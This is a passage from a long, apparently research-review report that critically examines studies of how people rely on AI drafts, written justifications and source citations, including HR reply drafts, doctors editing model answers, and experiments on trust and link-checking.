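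The usual table of reliance has no category for an answer that both accepts the wrong draft and corrects it. Ashktorab and colleagues see such answers as a possible drawback of having people write before they see the draft, because someone who already has a correct answer can add the draft to it. The screen may encourage this, since it shows both texts and lets the user combine them. According to the abstract, users "often" did this, but the paper doesn't report how many answers took each of the five forms, or how many of the appended answers came from the write-first group. Only about 18 answers used a hallucinated draft in any way.

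Writing first can also fail more simply, when a participant has no answer and takes one from the draft. One question was about the benefits of a retired employee who had taken a job at another company. A participant in the write-first group wrote, "I am sorry but I do not have that information." The AI draft they saw next contained a hallucinated claim that the retiree had to sign up with the new employer or see their benefits reduced. The participant's final answer repeated this in their own words, telling the retiree to sign up with the new employer for that reason. The ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised would be hard to apply here, because it is unclear whether to mark "I do not have that information" as right or wrong.

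Many people who rejected a sound draft copied text straight from the policy, whether or not it was relevant to the question. Such an answer can be faithful to the policy but still leave the employee to search for the part that applies. Some people who used a sound draft also padded it with irrelevant policy text. For instance, one reply about a reimbursement form went on to explain who was eligible for the benefits and when forms were due.

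### Sorting people into types

The team also classified the participants, counting 13 underreliers, six overreliers, six people who were both and nine appropriate reliers. Out of 48 points across all eight tasks, the appropriate reliers averaged 43.3, the underreliers 42.8, the overreliers 36.0 and those who were both 34.3. Based on these scores, the team suggests that underreliance may do less harm in writing than in decisions between fixed options.

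These numbers don't fit the rest of the paper. If participants used 92% of the sound drafts, they rejected only about 11, yet the paper counts 19 underreliers, including the six who were both. In one place, it defines an underrelier as someone who never used a sound draft. Each underrelier saw four sound drafts, so together they would have rejected 76. Elsewhere, the definition seems to compare each person's rejections with the median, which was zero. One rejection would then be enough to make someone an underrelier, but the 19 would still have rejected at least 19 drafts. A median of zero also means that at least 18 of the 34 participants rejected no sound drafts, which leaves at most 16 underreliers.

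So at least about eight of the 19 supposed underreliers must have used every sound draft they saw, and the group's high scores can't show that rejecting good drafts is harmless. The overreliers' low scores are easier to believe, since about 18 uses of hallucinated drafts could be spread among 12 people. But those scores are low partly by definition, because people were classed as overreliers for putting wrong text into an answer, and raters took points off for wrong text. The significance test behind the comparison also treats the totals as though they came from 272 people, when there were only 34.

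### Why copy logs and edit counts mislead

The raters' judgement of whether someone had used a draft took a lot of discussion, which a company could hardly repeat for every reply its staff send. Software can log copying automatically, so the interface had a copy button next to each draft, and the team compared the log with what the raters decided:

| | Copy logged | No copy logged |
|---|---|---|
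| Raters judged that the answer used the draft | 97 | 45 |
| Raters judged that it did not | 10 | 120 |

The log missed 45 of the 142 answers that used the draft, almost a third. The retiree's answer was one of these, because the participant had reworded the draft without pressing the button. The log also recorded a copy in ten tasks where the raters judged that the final answer did not use the draft. With the log alone, the measured rate of draft use would have been 39% instead of 52%.

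The raters also had to guess in some cases, because it is difficult to tell from the final text alone whether a draft influenced the writer. They counted the answer "Yes, your new employer's plan will become your primary medical coverage" as using the draft without copying it. The answer shares the "Yes" and the general subject with the draft on retirees' benefits, but a participant could have got both from the policy.

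Another way is to have a program compare the draft with the final text. Sobha (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Five policy staff at the Dutch Ministry of Finance worked with a chatbot that retrieved passages from their uploaded documents and used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, to write text. They had to produce a text of at least 500 words that summarised one document or compared two. They chatted with the system until they had a version they liked, then edited it by hand, and repeated the task four weeks later.

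Sobha used several measures to compare the version that each person chose with the text they submitted. One was the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the draft gives a ratio that allows for longer and shorter texts:

edit ratio = Levenshtein distance between draft and final text ÷ number of characters in the draft

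The average ratio fell from 0.06 in the first session to 0.01 in the second (p = 0.035, from six pairs of texts). In a 3,000-character summary, that would mean about 30 changed characters instead of about 180. Other measures also showed less editing. For example, BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, rose from 0.91 to 1.00. Sobha concludes that reliance on such systems grows with experience.

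It may do so, but the design allows for other explanations. In the first session, a fault let people start chatting before the system had finished indexing their documents, so the model sometimes answered without them. The fault was gone by the second session, so the later drafts may have needed less work. Participants were also repeating the task. And they could have done a good deal of their editing in the chat, where a session averaged 13 to 16 messages, including the chatbot's replies. If someone asks the chatbot to shorten a paragraph, the ratio doesn't include that change, because it only covers changes made after the person has chosen a version.

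The chatbot texts that people left almost unchanged weren't clearly good enough to use that way. Colleagues rated texts from the second session without being told which came from the chatbot. On completeness, the chatbot's texts averaged 3.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for texts that other staff had written without it. They scored higher on spelling and grammar, at 6.8 compared with 5.8. With five pairs of texts, none of these differences was significant. One participant described the summaries as broadly correct but said the false details made them distrustful.

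The ratio also can't distinguish an edit that removes an error from one that leaves it in. The leave draft from the HR experiment shows how badly it can go wrong. It reads "26 weeks within one year period. Your manager has to approve the application." That is 77 characters. With the made-up policy used earlier, which grants 20 weeks and doesn't mention managers, some possible edits come out like this:

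| Edit to the draft | Characters changed | Edit ratio | Unsupported content that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 26 with 20 | 1 | 0.01 | The one-year period and the manager's approval |
| Delete the sentence about the manager | 45 | 0.58 | The 26 weeks within one year |
| Put "Thank you for getting in touch." at the start | 32 | 0.42 | All of it |

Correcting the number of weeks is the most valuable single edit for the employee, but it scores only 0.01, which would suggest near-total reliance on the draft. Adding a polite greeting scores 0.42, even though it doesn't correct any errors.

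### What doctors leave unedited

Leaving a draft unedited doesn't necessarily mean that a person agrees with it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change in a draft. The doctors had no source document, so they could check the drafts only against their own knowledge. The study therefore shows what experts do when they can easily recognise a mistake.

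The doctors doing direct editing changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. In a discussion afterwards, one of them described a draft with the advice that patients could take a head bath one week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left it in because it was "not completely wrong". In the log, this draft looks the same as one he fully agreed with. A few colleagues admitted they had also skipped small corrections when a draft seemed good enough, and another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think.

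The timings suggest why. Doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 50 seconds when they edited a draft. Almost all of the time saved by direct editing therefore came from the drafts that doctors left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each (calculated from the published averages). These drafts were about 360 characters long, and 21 seconds is enough to read that much once. Such a tool therefore saves a doctor time only if the doctor finds most of its drafts acceptable as they are.

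In this study, that may not have harmed patients. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts. The answers written from scratch were also only about a quarter as long, which must have lowered their ratings for completeness.

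When the doctors did change a draft, they usually shortened it. Across direct edits and instructions, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 rewordings. The doctors nearly always removed closing advice to consult a doctor. Some corrections were small but fixed serious errors. For example, one doctor changed the answer from no to yes in a draft about whether surgeons put a needle in the eye. The amount of editing would mostly have measured how wordy GPT-4o's drafts were.

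Telling the model what to change was slower than doing it by hand. Answers that needed instructions took 85 seconds and, on average, between two and three instructions. In five cases, the model didn't do what the doctor meant. In one, it deleted the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third. The interface coloured every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

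### Which drafts clinicians use at work

Clinicians seem to ignore most of the AI drafts they get at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City between October 2023 and August 2024, and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts written for their replies to patients. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so not every unused draft is a case of underreliance.

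Some evidence suggests that clinicians pick the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automatic error checker over drafts for 1,570 messages. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. The errors that most often distinguished the discarded drafts are easy to see, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

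Some less visible faults were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For instance, failing to direct a patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more frequent. In 132 drafts, that is only one or two cases, so it could easily be chance. It is still plausible that clinicians miss an omitted warning more easily than a visible error such as a wrong name, because they have to think about what the reply should contain to notice the omission. The HR worker has the same difficulty with a draft that leaves out a condition in the policy.

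It is less clear whether the drafts save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live trials, clinicians rarely adopted the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did adopt. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and compared AI replies with real ones. They inferred the work of editing from the differences between texts and didn't time anyone. The eye surgeons, who were timed, took about as long to edit as to write, and took longer only when they instructed the model.

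### Comparing the draft, the final text and the source

The amount of editing is hard to interpret without knowing how each edit changed the meaning. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) studies edits that add or remove words of uncertainty in medical notes drafted by ambient AI, which listens to the appointment. When clinicians replaced part of a draft, they more often added such words than removed them. The eye surgeons wanted less uncertainty in their messages because they thought patients needed a definite answer. Changing "has pneumonia" to "may have pneumonia" barely affects any measure of similarity, but it can turn an unsupported claim into one that the appointment supports.

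People can also make a faithful draft worse. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) studies how clinicians edit hospital discharge summaries that a model drafted from the patient's notes. It gives a language model the draft, the final version and all the notes, and has it list and label every edit. It tells the model that a clinician's edit may correct the draft, but may also introduce an error, add something the notes don't support or only change the style. A study that used the final version as the standard would count all these edits as improvements. Some of the unsupported additions may be true, because a doctor who has treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down.

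Researchers who have the source document, the AI draft and the participant's final text can judge reliance claim by claim. In the hotel answer with the correct rule appended, the participant kept one unsupported claim from the draft and added one supported claim from the policy. A single label of "used" or "not used" would capture only one of these facts, and an edit ratio would capture neither. For the leave draft with its new greeting, the count would be two unsupported claims kept and none removed. A person or a model still has to decide whether the document supports each claim, and automatic judges make mistakes in that decision. The method would also miss the case of the doctor and the head bath, in which he accepted a claim he disagreed with, because there was no document to compare the claim with.

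## Do written justifications make people accept wrong answers?

If the 26-week reply came with two fluent sentences on why 26 weeks is right, they could make the reply easier to check or only easier to believe. Most experiments on this have used factual questions rather than drafts written from a document. In most of these experiments, people who saw a justification were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

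In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found an early version of this effect among people checking facts. They had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool a checker. Some participants saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, some saw a verdict with a short justification that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, and some saw both. Another group saw two justifications, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. GPT-3.5's single verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

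| What people saw | Correct judgments when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct judgments when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and justification | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and justification | 87% | 43% |
| Justifications for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with a justification did about as well as people with the passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the verdict was wrong, people with a justification did worse than people who had no help. Many said the justification looked convincing, especially when it contained quotations, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so went along with it.

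People accepted fewer wrong answers when GPT-3.5 argued both for and against a claim, but they then had to choose between two confidently worded texts. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. GPT-3.5 repeated this ranking in the text supporting the claim but correctly ranked him fifth in the text opposing it. Participants often chose whichever side sounded stronger, and they did no better overall than people who had read the passages.

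Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw about four wrong verdicts. Nobody saw the verdict alone, so the study also can't show whether the justification or the verdict misled people.

### An experiment that separates the answer from the justification

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while they each answered three questions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of these. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing in nine. In the remaining case it gave no answer. People who accepted a wrong answer were about as confident (6.15 out of 7) as people who accepted a right one (5.97).

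The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. In the other three cases, they changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had also given the right answer the second time.

Participants said that the justification, contradictions and links to sources affected whether they relied on a response. For example, one person accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about putting rice on a Go board, then opened the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the wrong board size.

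The main experiment tested these features on 308 adults in the United States. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with or without a one-paragraph justification and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so half of Theta's answers were wrong, though nobody was told this.

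The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare the text, asking it to argue for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. They took the links from the AI search engine Perplexity. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| Theta's answer | Shown with it | Accepted the answer | Ended with the right answer | Confidence (1–7) | Minutes spent | Opened a link | Wrote a follow-up question |
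|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing | 67.2% | 67.2% | 4.55 | 1.05 | – | 71.4% |
| Right | Justification | 78.2% | 78.2% | 5.26 | 1.08 | – | 28.2% |
| Right | Links | 73.4% | 73.4% | 5.50 | 1.24 | 28.2% | 34.4% |
| Right | Both | 79.9% | 79.9% | 5.83 | 1.30 | 25.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong | Nothing | 78.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 | 0.89 | – | 65.3% |
| Wrong | Justification | 82.8% | 17.2% | 5.47 | 1.05 | – | 27.6% |
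| Wrong | Links | 68.2% | 31.8% | 5.43 | 1.39 | 27.9% | 47.1% |
| Wrong | Both | 76.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 | 1.44 | 22.1% | 25.6% |

Averaged over responses with and without links, a justification raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7. For wrong answers, the rise was 8.7 points in responses with links and 4.6 points in responses without them. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 4.6-point rise could be due to chance, but the 8.7-point rise is unlikely to be.

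When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They took surprising facts from children's trivia books and kept the questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. One question was whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans (they don't). Many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how many people it misled. The ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised can't be calculated either, because nobody answered before seeing Theta's response. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

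Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no links, average ratings were high and nearly identical for right answers (5.52 out of 7) and wrong answers (5.51). Participants were also about equally likely to have a follow-up question whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Why links had a different effect

Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, probably because they gave people evidence that didn't depend on Theta. The justification for a wrong answer was written to support that answer, but the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they could contradict it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. When answers had no justification, links added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on a wrong answer and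 11 seconds to the time they spent on a right one, which is consistent with some people having to resolve a conflict between the answer and the sources.

Only 119 of the 308 participants opened any links, though, and people ended with the right answer more often when there were links, even if they didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, people were right 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% with links they didn't open, and 37.0% when they opened at least one. At face value, these figures mean that a little under half of the overall improvement came from cases in which nobody opened a link.

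Some participants may have learned enough from the web addresses, which were printed in full, without opening the links. For example, Theta wrongly denied that the eye has more than a million moving parts, but the address of a page listed beneath its answer included the words "over 2 million working parts". The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with, so the 37.0% doesn't show what would happen if everyone opened the links.

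Links raised confidence in wrong answers too, from 4.92 to 5.43 when the answers had no justification, and several participants said the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. The effect could be worse if the links led to unsuitable pages.

### Justifications that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One was meant to support the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it included population figures of over 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. One participant pointed out that "213 isn't two thirds of 430".

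People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the justification contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (p = 0.002). This suggests that a visible contradiction can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. However, the contradictions occurred in text that GPT-4o had produced and were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is between three questions and nine others. People may have been more likely to doubt those three wrong answers even without the contradictions. A firmer test would give different people the same wrong answer, some with a consistent justification and others with a contradictory one.

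The paper's introduction also says that people relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent justifications than on wrong answers with no justification. Going by the published figures, the difference is only about 3.5 points, which could easily be chance.

The count of three leaves out at least one justification whose figures were consistent with its answer but didn't support it. The answer was that more people have been to the Moon than to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, and the figures were 12 for the Moon and fewer than 20 for the trench. The trench could therefore have had 15 visitors, which is more than the Moon.

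### Longer explanations and more confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length and tone of explanations. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. In one set of experiments, the answers had a long explanation, a short one or none, leaving only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

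People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

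The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to the answers, was more informative (about 0.75 to 0.78) than the ratings of people who saw the models' ordinary explanations (about 0.59 to 0.60). The probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. The model would write "I am not sure" when its confidence was low, "I am somewhat sure" when it was moderate and "I am sure" when it was high. This narrowed the gap between people and models in telling right answers from wrong ones, and brought people's confidence closer to the models' actual accuracy. Without the matched wording, people might, for example, have been 80% confident in a set of answers of which only half were right.

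However, no participant used such a system. The researchers simulated it by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. Some improvement was almost certain, because people relied on how confident the wording sounded, and the wording now depended on an informative score. The method also fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer, as it could be about the 26 weeks.

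In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matching the wording did not improve their answers. People could better recognise when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer.

### Are people inattentive, or do they lack the knowledge?

These results could arise because people take a fluent, detailed justification as a sign of competence, because they don't read it closely, or because they read it but don't know enough to find the fault. The first explanation is compatible with either of the others, since someone who won't or can't assess the reasons still has to judge by something, and length and fluency are easy to see. It is harder to tell whether people are inattentive or lack knowledge. Slowing down might help inattentive readers, but those who lack knowledge need something to check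 against.

The effect of length supports the idea that people treat a justification as a sign of competence. So does the rise in confidence when Kim and colleagues added links, since most people didn't open them. In their think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants believed that ChatGPT's responses showed, at least partly, how it had reached its answer. Someone who believes this has more reason to trust a justification than someone who knows that the model may have written it after reaching its answer.

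The best evidence of inattention is that people accepted the wrong answer in about 70% of the cases where the justification contradicted itself. They didn't need to know anything about Brazil, for example, to see that 213 is about half of 430. They also had little incentive to check, because they were paid the same however well they did. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence from 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied on the chatbot least read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified its response, while those who relied on it most kept going back to its text. This is only a correlation, and people who knew less about the task may have needed to go back more.

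But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Contradictions in the justifications made a difference, so some people must have read them. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the main way that people with only a justification caught wrong verdicts, accounting for about 41% of those they caught.

The clearest evidence that people lack the knowledge to catch wrong answers comes from multiple-choice questions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. Paying more attention would therefore have helped them little. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it, but such self-ratings are a poor measure of what someone knows.

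The time people spent doesn't show whether they read the justifications. In Kim's experiment, a justification added only about two seconds to the time spent on a right answer, far less than it takes to read a paragraph. But that time included writing follow-up questions, and people wrote far more of these when there was no justification. They could have read the justification and still taken only two seconds longer because they wrote fewer questions.

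### When justifications help

A justification should be most useful when people can check its reasoning from what is in front of them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. These questions include the text people need to answer them. Each participant answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six by design. Each group had 20 students, who earned money for each correct answer.

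When the model was right, students who saw a justification chose its answer on 89.2% of the questions, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only the answer. Students who saw a justification also found the right answer more often when the model was wrong (47.5% compared with 27.5%). They scored 72.5% overall, higher than the model's 60%, so the justifications helped them more than copying its answers would have. Students who saw justifications written by human experts scored lower, at 55.5% overall.

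This is the strongest evidence here that a justification can expose errors as well as hide them, but the groups were small. The paper also prints the same statistical result for error recovery and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so it's unclear how well the error recovery finding is supported. Even with justifications, students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

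The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either text or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence increased only after the explanation. Here too, everything they needed was on the screen, so having the evidence available isn't always enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it is hard to match a verbal explanation to a picture, but the studies also used different models, so the cause is unclear.

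Justifications can also improve results simply because models are usually right. In Kim's experiment, if *p* is the share of Theta's answers that are right, the expected percentage of right final answers is:

links only: 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*)

links and a justification: 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.57. If people behaved as they did with Theta and the system were right 95% of the time, they would be right about 77% of the time with both and 71% with links alone. The gain comes entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers, and is slightly reduced because they also accept more wrong ones.

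That gain would probably be smaller for written drafts. Someone who rejects the right answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the wrong one, but a staff member who rejects a good draft loses some time and can still write a good reply from the policy. If she accepts the 26-week reply, though, the employee gets the wrong figure.

### What changes when the document is on the screen

Most of these participants had no document they could treat as the final authority. They had to judge claims about the world, often on subjects they knew nothing about. The staff member only has to judge whether the leave policy, which she can read in a few minutes, supports the draft. A lack of background knowledge should matter less for her, though she could still skip the reading.

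In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked details that a model had extracted from science news articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of these details wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and a third had a justification written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Participants with the paragraphs or the justification worked faster than those with the full article. Those with the paragraphs were also about as accurate as those with the article, but those with the justification missed more errors. They did so even though the model sometimes ignored its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in.

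That experiment shows the risk of reading a justification instead of the source. The HR worker would have both, so the closest evidence for her situation is from the two experiments that added a justification to links or passages. In Kim's experiment, adding a justification to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. In the fact-checking experiment, adding a verdict and justification to the passages lowered accuracy from 54% to 43% on claims where the verdict was wrong, though the experiment had so few participants that the drop could be due to chance.

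Both results suggest that a justification could still weaken her check of the policy, but neither gives a usable estimate of how often this would happen. Links take people away from the page, and ten Wikipedia passages come to almost 1,900 words, more than three times the length of the average HR document in the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues. Participants in that experiment used only 13% of the hallucinated drafts when they had the document beside them, but none of those drafts came with a justification.

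## Do citations lead people to check the source?

The 26-week reply might come with a numbered link to the policy's section on length of leave. The HR worker could follow the link, read the section and find the mistake. She could also assume from the link that the policy supports the reply, and send it without checking the section.

If citations mainly lead people to check sources, people should open a fair share of the sources and lose confidence in a claim when its source doesn't support it. If people mainly treat citations as a substitute for checking, they should open few sources but still trust cited answers more, and an irrelevant citation should raise trust nearly as much as a relevant one. Both could also be true, for different people or for the same person depending on how busy they are.

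### How often people open a source

The lowest figure comes from Google searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses the browsing of a panel of users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary with cited sources, and people clicked one of those sources on only 1% of visits to pages with an overview. This probably understates checking, because people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, and some of them may have been checking the overview. Many others may have wanted a quick fact that wasn't worth checking, or may not have read the overview. On pages without an overview, people clicked a result on 15% of visits. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the kind of query, but they had only observational data and don't claim that overviews caused it.

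People open more sources when someone asks them to judge an answer, though still not many. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine systems, including mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included why leaves change colour in the fall and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The students had to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but the researchers didn't mention the references. Students used the references most in ChatGPT, where the rates were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

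It is unclear from the main text whether these are shares of references or of answers, which matters because ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. The ranking of the systems is also unreliable because only 12 students took part. Students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, which Ouyang and Narechania interpret as a possible "trust gap", where users accept content without validating it. But students can be satisfied with an answer without trusting it, and a student who learned at school why leaves change colour can judge the answer without a source.

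People describe their own checking very differently. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified the answers, and 14 said they always did. The rest said they verified some, most commonly by searching online or reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

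The survey and the logs don't necessarily conflict, because the survey counts people who check sources and the logs count visits to sources. Someone who opens a source once in a hundred answers can truthfully say that she sometimes verifies them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked at least one, but together they checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (just under 10%). Even this was a generous measure of checking, since participants only had to hover over the citation number until the web address appeared.

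People who click a citation aren't always checking the text. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examines logs from Asta, a tool that writes reports on scientific questions with links to papers. Users were slightly more likely to click citation links in reports that a language model had rated as high quality. The correlation was tiny (0.026), but we would expect a negative one if people clicked mainly because they doubted the text. Some users were presumably looking for papers to read.

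### Sources on display

Perhaps people would look at sources more often if they didn't have to leave the page. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested this with 394 people, who each wrote a short essay on a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. The researchers told them to use credible and accurate information and to exchange at least four messages with a chatbot, which ran on Perplexity's sonar-pro model. One group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the same details for each source (its title, its web domain and a snippet of text) in different layouts:

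| Where the source details appeared | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| In a list that the user had to expand | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| On a card that popped up over the citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| In a visible list below each response | 26.7 | not stated |
| In a sidebar, level with the citation | 24.0 | not stated |

Participants in all four groups rarely clicked, and most never opened a source. The highest figure was 0.85 clicks per session of nearly five messages, or less than one click for every five responses.

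The visible layouts produced about five times as many hovers, but it is hard to know how many were attempts to read. The cursor passes over a list at the end of every response whenever someone scrolls down, and the software counted each pass as a hover. People may also have read the visible snippets without hovering over them, which the software would have missed. Eye-tracking would be a better measure.

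The pop-up card had the fewest clicks, and He and Liu suggest that the preview gave people less reason to open the page. This does no harm if the preview contains the sentence that supports the claim, because reading that sentence is a good check and takes a few seconds. But if the preview only shows that the page is on the right subject, users may stop before reaching the information they need. For the leave reply, a preview that reads "Length of leave: how long each type of leave lasts" would look reassuring but wouldn't mention 26 weeks.

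### Do citations raise trust by themselves?

Ding and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of having a citation from the effect of its relevance. In March 2024, 303 people each typed in ten questions of their own and read ChatGPT's answers, which were generated by GPT-4 and cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. The system found relevant citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and attaching the top results. For random citations, it attached web addresses from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 10.

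Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The test for the number of citations treats about 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, so its results look more certain than they are.

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. This would be the strongest evidence that people treat citations as a substitute for checking, but the main text doesn't directly compare all the answers with random citations to those with none. It compares only the answers whose random citations people had hovered over. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Random citations therefore don't seem to have raised trust among people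 who looked at them.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less, even though they looked at the citations for only one answer in ten and couldn't tell that a source was irrelevant without looking. One possible reason is that each participant saw the same kind of citation throughout. Someone who hovered over a citation on the second question and saw an unrelated address may have doubted the remaining answers without hovering again.

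Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them, so distrust leads to checking. The abstract instead describes a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests that checking lowered trust. Participants chose whether to check and gave their only rating after they had had the chance to do so, so the data can't show whether distrust led to checking, checking lowered trust, or both.

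#### Preferences for answers with more citations

A much larger dataset seems to show the same indifference to relevance. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from a public website where users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength *s* and predicts the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

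P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + β*x*))

Here, *x* is the normalised difference between the two answers on a feature, such as the number of citations, and β is that feature's weight. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and one answer is one unit higher on the normalised citation scale, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%.

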